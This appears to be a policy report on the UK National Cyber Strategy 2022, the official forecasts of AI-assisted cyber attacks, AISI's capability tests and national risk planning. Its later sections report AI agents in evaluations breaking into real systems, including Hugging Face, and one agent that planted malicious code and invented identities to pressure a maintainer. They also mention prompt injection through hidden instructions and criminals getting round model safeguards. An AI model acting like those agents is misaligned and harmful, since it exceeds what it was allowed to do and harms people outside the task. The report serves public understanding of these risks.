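# The UK National Cyber Strategy 2022 and artificial intelligence in cyber security policy

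## What the 2022 strategy said about artificial intelligence

The Cabinet Office's *National Cyber Strategy 2022* (2021) is the British government's plan for defending the country in cyberspace and for using cyberspace to its advantage. Ministers published it on 15 December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It sets outcomes to reach by 2025 and a vision for 2030. It replaced the National Cyber Security Strategy, which ran from 2016 to 2021, and has a wider scope that includes industrial policy, diplomacy and offensive operations as well as defence. Artificial intelligence (AI) has a small place in it, mostly as a technology for Britain to secure, sell and use for protection. Official attention has since moved towards how AI helps attackers, which the National Cyber Security Centre now forecasts in published assessments. The strategy's promised successor has been delayed.

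### Cyber power, the five pillars and the money

The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the work of other departments, is responsible for the strategy. It also has overall responsibility for the security of critical national infrastructure, meaning systems such as energy, water, health and finance whose loss would seriously harm the country. The National Security Council, the committee of senior ministers that the prime minister chairs, sits above the Cabinet Office.

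Two operational bodies do much of the technical work. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2017 as part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is the UK's technical authority on cyber security. It manages the response to nationally significant incidents, advises departments on policy and regulation, and runs automated services that protect the public. One of these, Active Cyber Defence, took down 2.3 million malicious campaigns in one year. The National Cyber Force, formed in 2020, carries out offensive operations to disrupt the systems of hostile states, terrorists and criminals. It brings together staff from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory under one command.

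The strategy's central idea is "cyber power", which the Cabinet Office defined as a state's ability to protect and promote its interests in and through cyberspace. Defending a hospital's network is action *in* cyberspace, while action *through* it affects something beyond the network, as when British forces and GCHQ used cyber operations against the communications and propaganda of Daesh, the Islamic State group, during the battle of Mosul. The Cabinet Office added that a state can lose cyber power faster than older kinds of power, because new advances make leading capabilities obsolete.

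Each of the five pillars matches one dimension of cyber power:

- Pillar 1 concerns people, skills, research and the cyber security industry.
- Pillar 2 concerns resilience: how well government, businesses, infrastructure operators and citizens withstand attacks and recover from them.
- Pillar 3 concerns the technologies on which cyber power depends.
- Pillar 4 concerns international influence, including the rules that govern cyberspace.
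- Pillar 5 concerns detecting, disrupting and deterring adversaries.

The government promised £2.6 billion over three years for cyber and "legacy IT" (roughly, old systems that their makers no longer fully support), in addition to funding for the National Cyber Force. The previous strategy had £1.9 billion over five years, so annual spending would rise from about £380 million to about £870 million, although the totals are not fully comparable because the new one includes legacy IT. The Cabinet Office did not publish how much of the £2.6 billion was for AI.

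### The passages on AI

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), a ten-year programme for AI skills, research, adoption and regulation, left the task of "building security into the development of AI" to the cyber strategy, which appeared three months later. The cyber strategy contained rather little on the subject.

The strategy's main passage on AI is one bullet point in the Pillar 3 chapter, in a list of seven technologies "vital to cyber power". AI comes second, after mobile data networks and ahead of blockchain, semiconductors, cryptographic authentication, the Internet of Things and quantum technologies. The Cabinet Office gave two reasons for including it. AI systems need securing, and AI could improve cyber security in tasks such as network monitoring, where software watches traffic for signs of intrusion. Securing AI means preventing attackers from corrupting the data from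 which a model learns, or from feeding it an input designed to make it err. Neither aim had a deadline, a budget or a named owner. The Cabinet Office wrote only that it expected to prioritise technologies such as these, and that the list was neither exhaustive nor fixed.

The strategy made a more definite commitment on chips. By 2025 the UK was to hold an even stronger position in the design of secure microprocessors, building on Digital Security by Design, a programme that redesigns processors to make software flaws harder for attackers to exploit. According to the Cabinet Office, 70 per cent of current vulnerabilities exploit a weakness in processor design that engineers have known about since the 1970s. The government had put £70 million into the programme, and it now undertook to apply the same experience to AI processors "to give UK vendors an international advantage". A safer chip would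 protect an AI system from some kinds of attack, but it would not prevent a criminal from using the system to do harm.

AI also appears in a footnote in the same chapter, as something to protect from theft. The government promised technical leadership and advice on the risks of foreign investment to protect British research and intellectual property. It would pay particular attention to six sectors, including AI, in the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers screen investments.

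The strategy also covered technical standards, the agreed specifications to which companies build their products. The Cabinet Office undertook to pilot an AI standards hub to support British participation in the international bodies where companies and governments negotiate these specifications. The UK government had already listed the pilot among its AI strategy's actions for the following six months. It had also described similar work in progress, in which the NCSC had led a report on the security of AI data supply chains at ETSI, a European standards body. Of the cyber strategy's AI items, standards offered the clearest way to make AI systems themselves more secure, since a specification can require developers to protect training data before they sell a product.

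Under Pillar 5, the NCSC was to continue researching with the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI and data science, whether machine learning could detect certain types of cyber attack. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The government did not commit to putting a detector into service.

Under Pillar 4, the government planned an international diplomatic campaign to promote human rights, diversity and gender equality in the design and use of cyberspace. The campaign would cover "bias in Artificial Intelligence algorithms", internet shutdowns and online safety. Bias here means unfair treatment of people by automated systems, rather than attackers' interference with those systems.

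The strategy's other mentions of AI commit the government to almost nothing, but they help explain why it says so little on the subject. In the foreword Steve Barclay, the minister in charge, wrote that the government's plans for AI and data policy would keep the country "on the front foot". In the summary of what was new, the Cabinet Office named AI, quantum technologies and data as areas where earlier strategies had begun the work, and made its own further commitments on processor design, cryptography and the security of industrial control equipment. An annex on related policies likewise attributes measures for "cyber-secure innovation in AI-enabled systems" to the National AI Strategy. Ministers had assigned the security of AI to the cyber strategy in September, but in December the Cabinet Office pointed back to the AI strategy. The glossary describes AI as a computing system coded to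 "think for itself" and gives medical diagnosis, drug discovery and predictive maintenance as examples.

The chapters on Pillars 1 and 2 and the chapter on delivery do not mention AI. The omission from Pillar 2 matters most, because that chapter covers the hospitals, councils, power companies and firms that have to withstand attacks. It also sets some of the most demanding targets in the plan. Government's critical functions were to be "significantly hardened" by 2025, and every public-sector organisation was to be resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030. Because the 2030 target covers known vulnerabilities, anything that speeds up their discovery makes it harder to meet.

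The omission is defensible as far as the choice of measures is concerned. The measures in the chapter, including assessment against a common framework, basic security certification and incident rehearsals, help against an attack whether or not it involved AI. However, a view about AI would have been useful for judging how fast organisations must take them.

### The threat as the Cabinet Office saw it

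The Cabinet Office judged ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, to be the most significant cyber threat facing the UK in 2021. Its examples included Hackney Council, which suffered many months of disruption after an attack in October 2020, and the Irish health service, whose hospitals lost normal use of their networks for more than ten days in May 2021. The state operations it described included Russia's compromise of the software company SolarWinds, which affected 18,000 organisations, and the Chinese state-backed attack on Microsoft Exchange, which affected more than 250,000 servers. It judged that China's development would probably be the biggest single influence on the UK's cyber security over the next ten years.

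The strategy also said that the Cabinet Office expected high-end cyber capabilities to become commodities and spread to more states and criminal groups. This forecast didn't mention AI but bears directly on it. When a capability that once required the staff of an intelligence agency becomes a product, a buyer with modest skill can do what only an expert could do before. A growing industry was already selling sophisticated tools and lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors of every type.

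The government therefore planned to act against the commercial and criminal marketplaces that supply such capabilities. This makes sense when someone sells a finished attack tool, but it works less well when a general-purpose AI model helps its user write one, because the supplier may be a lawful company with millions of ordinary customers and there is no criminal marketplace to close. The Cabinet Office described a result, more attackers with better tools, but considered only one of the ways it could come about.

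The strategy came closest to describing AI as a threat in a single sentence on emerging technologies. It said that digital twins (virtual replicas of physical objects or processes), quantum computing and "large-scale autonomous systems" would open up new capabilities for attackers and defenders, just as ransomware gangs were already exploiting cryptocurrencies. The strategy's glossary defines an "autonomous system" as a collection of internet networks whose routing one organisation controls, a long-established term in network engineering. That definition hardly fits here, and the phrase probably refers to machines that act without human direction, but the strategy neither explained it nor returned to it.

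The UK government had already warned in its AI strategy of "sophisticated attacks on consumers or critical infrastructure" and written of protecting the country from "bad actors using AI". It had also said that central government would work with the national security agencies to treat AI as a top-level security issue. But the warning took up only a few sentences and did not explain how such attacks might work, so the Cabinet Office had little to carry over. The public AI systems of 2021 were also unable to plan and complete an intrusion by themselves. Leaving out attackers' use of AI was a defensible judgement at the time for outcomes due in 2025, but it is harder to defend in a vision for 2030.

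### How ministers were to steer it

The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office, led the strategy overall. The role included developing the strategy, running its investment programme, coordinating work on resilience and normally chairing the government's emergency meetings on cyber incidents. The Home Secretary was responsible for countering cyber crime. The Foreign Secretary was responsible for GCHQ, and therefore for the NCSC, and shared responsibility for the National Cyber Force with the Defence Secretary. The Digital Secretary, who had also presented the National AI Strategy to Parliament, led on Pillars 1 and 3, which contained most of the AI items. The Cabinet Office's list of duties assigns no minister a task that mentions AI.

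A deputy national security adviser was to lead officials in delivering the strategy, and the National Security Council was to monitor implementation and consider its overall balance. Both would use a performance framework, a set of measures linking activities to the outcomes for 2025. The Cabinet Office did not publish the framework because it contained sensitive information, and promised annual progress reports instead.

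NCSC Assessment, the editorially independent part of the NCSC that judges the cyber threat from secret and open sources, was to help evaluate whether the strategy was meeting its objectives. This meant that changes in the threat could inform the review of the plan. Under Pillar 3, the government also promised a new internal function to anticipate scientific and technical advances and their consequences for cyber security. Either arrangement could have brought AI into the review. The planned expansion of the NCSC's own research had a different emphasis, with a new hub in Manchester focusing on areas such as transport and "connected places" (smart cities).

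### The progress report of August 2023

The UK government's *National Cyber Strategy 2022 Annual Progress Report 2022-2023* (2023), published on 14 August 2023, was the first public test of these arrangements. In the foreword, Oliver Dowden, by then Deputy Prime Minister and Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, wrote that geopolitical and technological change had already outpaced the government's high expectations because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and rapid advances in AI. He added that the national security community was giving priority to understanding how states, criminals and other groups might use AI to attack the UK, and was also looking at how AI could strengthen resilience. The 2021 text of the strategy had not addressed the use of AI to attack the UK.

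The record of completed work on AI is short. In October 2022 the government opened the promised AI Standards Hub, through which the National Physical Laboratory, the British Standards Institution and the Alan Turing Institute help British organisations learn about AI standards and take part in writing them. It also said its technological horizon scanning had helped make security one of the principles in the AI White Paper, its 2023 proposals for regulating AI. It reported an investment of £18.9 million in Northern Ireland's cyber security and AI sector.

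The UK government reported nothing on three of the 2021 commitments: secure AI processors, the Turing Institute's research on detecting attacks, and bias in algorithms. Digital Security by Design continued, but the government did not report extending it to AI chips. These omissions from a public document are weak evidence that work had stopped, especially since ministers said they could not disclose everything. The internal performance framework had grown to 120 indicators, with reports every six months and a red, amber or green rating for each outcome. The ratings were not published, so outsiders could not tell whether any of them covered AI.

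The plans for the following year were more specific about the weaknesses of AI than the original strategy. The UK government explained that attackers can manipulate AI algorithms so that they raise false alarms or miss an intrusion. The AI that it had hoped in 2021 would monitor networks would therefore need defending too. The government promised to work on securing AI and machine learning, and cited a new expert taskforce with £100 million and a global summit on AI safety that autumn. All of this is in the chapter on technology. The chapters on resilience and on countering adversaries, where Dowden's question about hostile use would have had practical consequences, still did not mention AI.

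## Official forecasts of how AI changes cyber attacks

The 2021 strategy predicted, without mentioning AI, that advanced attack tools would spread. Between October 2023 and November 2026 the government published four forecasts of how AI would affect cyber attacks. One was in a general paper on generative AI, and the other three came from NCSC Assessment. The early forecasts are mostly about phishing emails, and the later ones are mostly about finding and exploiting software flaws.

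### How an NCSC Assessment is made

Analysts at NCSC Assessment combine classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, and draw on experts in government, companies and allied countries. They follow the standards of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that sets methods for analysts across government. Ministers see some of the work before the public does. When Pat McFadden, then Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, launched the May 2025 forecast, he said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", as Tech Monitor reported. The public versions include very little of the evidence for their judgements, so outsiders can check them only against later events.

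The analysts choose their words from a fixed scale, the probability yardstick:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Two of the terms are easy to misread. A "realistic possibility" is only slightly worse than an even chance, and an "unlikely" event should still happen about three times in ten. The scale measures only probability, so an "almost certain" development may be trivial. Many of the "almost certain" judgements about AI could hardly turn out false, such as the judgement that it will make parts of an intrusion more efficient. Judgements that specify a date and a definite event are more informative, but there are fewer of them.

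### From phishing to software flaws, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, shortly before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government published *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*. The paper forecast that generative AI would amplify existing risks more than create new ones. Attackers would use it to tailor phishing messages (which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files) and to copy malware, making intrusions faster and larger. Unskilled attackers would almost certainly gain abilities they previously lacked. The paper described AI's use in finding software flaws as less mature, and full automation of hacking by 2025 as unlikely.

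On 24 January 2024, the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which looked two years ahead. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, but unevenly. It graded how much AI would help three classes of attacker at five stages of an attack. Novices would gain most, with a "significant uplift (from low base)" in phishing, because language models remove the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to give fraudulent emails away. All three classes would get better at exfiltration, the theft of data, because AI can pick out what is valuable in a large haul. The NCSC expected AI to give minimal or no help with lateral movement, in which an intruder spreads from the first machine to others on the network.

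The NCSC reasoned that AI could generate malware able to evade security filters only if it was trained on good data about exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). It saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had enough of this data. Other attackers would lack it, so advanced uses were highly likely to stay with well-resourced attackers and were unlikely to appear before 2025. There was also a realistic possibility that such barriers would weaken as better models spread. The NCSC assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" during the period and advised keeping that assumption under review. Ransomware was the only criminal business it singled out, judging that AI would likely contribute to it by giving criminals more ways into systems.

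The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, shifted the focus to AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development, which means finding flaws in code or configuration and writing code to use them. It forecast that this would highly likely be the most significant development. For skilled attackers, this included "zero-days", flaws for which no fix exists. It also forecast that only highly capable states would realise AI's full potential in advanced operations. Most other groups would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open-source models, and skilled criminals would highly likely try to get around the safeguards on those models and sell the result as a service to novices.

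The 2025 assessment also covered attacks on AI systems themselves, which its predecessor had expressly excluded. As companies connect models to their data and machinery, an attacker can reach the wider system by hiding instructions in a document that the model reads. The NCSC judged that these connections almost certainly give adversaries more places to attack, particularly in critical national infrastructure. It also warned that developers racing to market might prioritise release dates over security.

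### The warnings of 2026

Official language became more urgent during 2026. On 22 June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued a joint statement, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya called rare in *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). The agencies expected advanced models to raise cyber risk over the coming months, whereas the NCSC usually looks two years ahead. *The AI shift in cyber risk*, by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, addressed organisations' leaders and treated the risk as a matter for boards as well as technicians.

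In a speech the same month, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, disclosed a new assessment's judgement that by 2028 attackers were highly likely to use AI against known flaws in the old technology of critical national infrastructure. ITPro quoted the speech in *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the NCSC had handled more than 200 incidents affecting that infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May, and believed that about three-quarters had links to states.

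The NCSC published its full set of forecasts to 2028 in November, in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* and its annual review. Constantin (2026) reported in *NCSC annual review* that a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure involving AI-powered malware is highly likely by 2028, as is the routine use of AI in cyber operations by China, Russia and other states. China is the state best placed to use AI against British infrastructure and highly likely has the intent. The ransomware forecast is a much weaker claim if "AI-powered" includes malware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help than if it covers only malware that queries a model while it runs.

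The other threats described in the review are more familiar. The NCSC called China's activity the most sophisticated and sustained challenge to the UK and Russia the most audacious threat. One of the review's case studies was the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which could have cut power to 500,000 people and which the UK and EU blamed on Russia's security service. Constantin also reported that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a public-facing application or remote service. In the review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC analysts thought AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. According to O'Sullivan's *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026),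 attackers would mainly use AI to scale up existing techniques instead of handing whole attacks to autonomous systems.

| Forecast | Where AI helps attackers most | Time to patch | Advanced or automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government paper, October 2023, to 2025 | Phishing, copying malware | No central judgement | Full automation "unlikely" by 2025 |
| NCSC, January 2024, two years | Phishing and other deception | AI "highly likely" to make the race harder | Advanced uses "unlikely" before 2025 |
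| NCSC, May 2025, to 2027 | Finding and exploiting flaws ("highly likely") | AI "almost certainly" shortens it | Full automation of advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027 |
| NCSC, November 2026, to 2028 | Speeding up existing techniques ("highly likely") | Exploits may arrive before patches | Mostly AI assistance, not autonomous attacks |

### The race to patch

When a software company publishes an update to fix a flaw, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, work out how to exploit it, and search the internet for machines that nobody has updated. Defenders have to notice the announcement, test the update and install it before attackers reach their machines.

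AI shortens several steps of an attack. In January 2024 the NCSC stressed that the search for vulnerable machines would become quicker and more precise. In May 2025 it stressed the writing of exploits, and wrote that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation "has shrunk to days" and would almost certainly fall further. It judged that this was highly likely to increase the threat to critical infrastructure and its suppliers, especially where the computers that control physical equipment are poorly secured. The IT Nerd (2026) reported in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028* that by November 2026 the NCSC was warning that attackers might exploit flaws before organisations had deployed the patches.

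Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first. This works well for a software company with skilled engineers, but it helps the organisations that use the software less, because every flaw a well-meaning researcher discloses starts another race between users installing the fix and attackers exploiting the flaw. ABC News reported in *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) that governments and companies hurried in late October 2026 to update PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, after AI helped to uncover two critical flaws in it. Edinburgh City Council took its website offline.

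Infrastructure operators also have rational reasons to delay patches, according to Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted by The IT Nerd. A patch that disables a controller at a water treatment works causes the outage it was meant to prevent. Krell said that finding the flaws "was never the hard part". If he is right, AI speeds up the attackers' work without removing the defenders' main bottleneck, which is safe testing by people who know the plant.

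### The digital divide

The second argument starts from the fact that AI helps both attackers and defenders. In May 2025 the NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It therefore considered a digital divide almost certain between organisations that could keep pace with attackers and a large proportion that could not. It concluded that "cyber security at scale" would matter more, since protection built one organisation at a time will not reach those that have fallen behind.

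The divide between well-defended and poorly defended organisations existed long before language models. Banks, for example, were already better defended than parish councils. AI plausibly makes weak defences more dangerous. An attacker with limited staff has to choose targets, so many poorly defended organisations escape attack. If a machine can look for weaknesses with little staff time, fewer will escape.

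The public sector is a likely place for the divide to open. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, cites the National Audit Office's reasons why departments struggle to replace old systems: cost, skills gaps, culture and fragmented responsibility. AI cannot modernise such software by itself, and mistakes could have severe effects. The NCSC judged in 2025 that if security measures did not improve fast enough, there was a realistic possibility (40 to 50 per cent) of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. Unlike most of the other judgements, this one depends on what defenders do.

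### What AISI's tests found

The NCSC's forecasts rest partly on secret material, but the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, publishes measurements. In one method, AISI times human experts on hacking tasks, or estimates how long they would need, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The revision raises the implied growth over a year from a little under threefold to nearly sixfold.

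Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. They did so well on the longest tasks, which run to 12 hours, that the test could barely measure their ability. The exact doubling time is uncertain because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more and few human timings for those. There is little doubt about the direction of the trend, and the research group METR found a similar pace on ordinary software tasks.

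AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, as Computing reported in *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A later version completed it in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. Those networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

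AISI spent five months building its next range, Zero Energy, working with the NCSC, and planted no route for the attacker to find. The range imitates the office network of a fictional research firm and follows many recommended defences. KBY Technologies reports in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all twelve runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that finished, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes.

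The NCSC responded to the results on the day they came out, 1 December 2026, with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It told organisations that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were now likely out of date, and that they should patch internet-facing systems within hours. It said it was possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those below its basic standards. It also said that nobody should take the results as proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

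That caution is justified, because Zero Energy has no security team, cloud systems or real users, and KBY Technologies reported that a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. The tests do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network. AISI had also switched off the developers' safeguards, which a criminal using a public service would first have to defeat. Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model succeeded on none of the company's "Elite" challenges and on 39 per cent of its "Hard" ones, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

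Safeguards matter less for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2025, AISI found that these models trailed the best closed models by six to ten months in cyber skills. The gap has since fallen to four to six months, and the NCSC now expects comparable capability to reach open models during 2027. If it does, states with money and training data will lose some of the advantage described in the 2024 and 2025 assessments.

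### The forecasts against events

The broad early judgements have held up, although the evidence often comes only from the NCSC itself. The NCSC (2024) wrote in its annual review that criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, much as it had forecast in January 2024. The argument that attackers would need their own exploit data to train a model has held up less well. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra discovered exploitable zero-days in browser and operating system targets without human direction. An attacker with access to such a model does not need a private archive of exploits, because the developer has already done the training.

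In January 2024 the NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of operations would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI. Its 2026 annual review, published last month, recorded 80 nationally significant incidents, out of 337 incidents that needed its support and 1,831 reports. The previous review recorded 204 nationally significant incidents, according to TechRound. The comparison holds only if the NCSC classified incidents the same way in both years, and better defences could hide a growing threat, but the fall does not support the forecast. Horne has since warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, as The Straits Times reported in *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), so the next count will be a fairer test.

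In May 2025 the NCSC made the most testable of these forecasts, that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely to be developed in the period to 2027 and that skilled people would need to "remain in the loop". In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during tests after being told they were in a simulation.

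AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the safeguards, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution.

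None of these was an attack by a hostile state or a criminal gang, so the 2025 judgement still stands on who would use the technology. But the judgement also covered what could be developed, and there it looks wrong, or at least early signs are strongly against it. Well before the end of 2027, agents chose and carried out intrusions into real organisations with nobody directing them. The analysts had allowed for being wrong, since "unlikely" allows a chance of up to 35 per cent, and they had also written that "technical surprise is likely".

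In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The companies withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 assessment covered the use of AI to break encryption; the 2025 text mentioned weak encryption only as a careless practice by AI developers. Flaws in an algorithm also take longer to fix than a flaw in one company's program, which needs one patch, because the algorithm must be replaced in every product that relies on it.

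## How the forecasts enter national risk planning

The NCSC forecasts what attackers will be able to do, but which emergencies the country prepares for depends largely on the National Security Risk Assessment. This is the government's classified comparison of the most serious risks to the UK, from floods and pandemics to terrorism and cyber attacks. Its public version is the National Risk Register, and the latest edition came out on 14 July 2026. AI has no score of its own in the register, and the main score for cyber attacks on infrastructure was the same in 2026 as in 2025, although the NCSC's forecasts had become more urgent in between.

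### How the assessment works

Each risk has an owner, usually the department that deals with the subject day to day. Under an older internal guide to the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), departments that wanted to add or change a risk had to give their reasons and cite original sources. A change in "an attacker's capability or intent" counted as grounds for a revision, and an NCSC forecast about AI fits that description well.

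To be included, an event had to be a credible possibility within two years, which in general meant a chance of at least 1 in 100,000 in the next year. An attack qualified if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and the capability, and that the UK was vulnerable. A steering group then asked whether the event would have consequences that no other risk covered, or was much more likely than other risks with similar consequences. AI rarely adds a new kind of consequence. For example, a town that loses its water supply in an attack needs the same tankers whether or not the attacker used a language model. There is therefore no obvious need for a separate entry on AI-assisted attacks.

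The owner next writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. It is a planning tool, not a prediction. Owners can consult the intelligence agencies, infrastructure operators and academics.

They then score the scenario. For impact, they grade seven kinds of harm from 0 to 5 (to human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations) and combine the grades into one score. Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two for attacks. For attacks, assessors weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their targets, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025)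 gives these bands:

| Score | Likelihood | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Likelihood and impact are separate scores, so an event can score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Expert panels, each with an independent chair, challenge the results. The older method included a panel for cyber risks.

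Finally, officials place every risk on a grid of likelihood against impact. Under the older method, risks in the red part of the grid were likely to need their own plans, and planners could cover most of the others by preparing for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of a service. Officials also check whether the country could cope. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office's progress report on emergency planning, says the government reviewed 23 response capabilities against assumptions drawn from the worst-case scenarios. For the first time, a dedicated team was assigned to challenge the review's conclusions. Defence Online (2026) reports that ministers and hundreds of officials will practise responding to "hybrid" attacks on the UK, which combine military and other means, in a home defence exercise in 2027.

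### What the public can see

The 2026 register covers 95 risks, including eight linked scenarios. It describes each scenario, shows its place on the grid and lists the capabilities a response would need. The government does not publish the intelligence behind the scores, and it leaves out some highly sensitive subjects altogether.

It also groups some sensitive risks and publishes only the average of their scores. Risk 11, "cyber attacks on infrastructure", is one of these groups. Averaging protects information that would help an attacker, but it also hides changes in individual risks. If the likelihood score of one risk in a group of seven rose from 3 to 5, the group's average would rise by less than 0.3.

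The public version can also lag behind the classified one. In April 2026 the National Police Chiefs’ Council's *Supplementary Written evidence* to a parliamentary inquiry described a cyber attack on police systems as a new risk in the classified assessment that was "not yet in the public version". The risk appeared in the register in July.

### Where AI appears in the documents

Officials distinguish acute risks from chronic ones. An acute risk is a discrete event, such as a wildfire, that may need an emergency response. A chronic risk is a continuing problem that wears down security, the economy or ways of life, often over many years, and can make acute events more likely or more serious. The government had removed chronic risks from the classified assessment by 2022. Because it treats AI as a chronic risk, AI could not receive a score in the registers that followed.

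In the foreword to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023*, ministers wrote that AI was transforming the world. The chapter on method treated AI as a factor in other risks and gave disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness as examples, but not cyber attacks. The January 2025 edition repeated the passage and added a list of chronic risks, which included AI and "changes in the nature of cybersecurity threats" as separate items.

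The National Security Strategy 2025, published that June, sets priorities for security policy as a whole and does not score individual risks. Officials cited it in the 2026 risk documents for its general description of "radical uncertainty" and persistent threats from states. The Resilience Action Plan, published in July 2025, sets out the government's programme for preparing the country for emergencies of all kinds. The government released its *Chronic Risks Analysis* alongside the plan. The analysis covers 26 risks in seven themes and was the first official assessment devoted to medium- and long-term risks. It lists AI as a risk in its own right for the first time, in an entry on the "impacts from use and capability" of the technology, and has a separate entry for cyber threats. Neither entry appears on the register's grid, because the government considers probability scores less useful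 for problems that build up slowly.

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Cabinet Office written answer, Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the government kept all risks under review and already treated AI as a chronic risk. The additions the government announced in July did not include loss of control.

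The July 2026 documents treat AI differently. The Cabinet Office's progress report on the Resilience Action Plan lists risks from AI to the economy, jobs and social trust. The same paragraph mentions a sharp rise in serious cyber attacks on supply chains, but attributes only deepfakes to AI. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) states that AI can automate the launch of cyber attacks, make them faster and more efficient, and let less skilled people carry them out. According to the guide, risk owners must also give evidence, at every update, of how chronic risks such as AI affect acute events. A department that owns a cyber scenario therefore has to consider AI, even though AI has no scenario of its own, and has a formal way to use the NCSC's forecasts when it scores the risk.

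### A worked example: the attack on a water company

One of the new scenarios in the 2026 register is a cyber attack on water infrastructure. In the scenario, an attacker gets into a water company's operational technology (the computers that control its physical equipment) and releases destructive malware, leaving the company unable to see or control its systems. A large population suffers major disruption to its water and wastewater services, some people die, and recovery could take several months.

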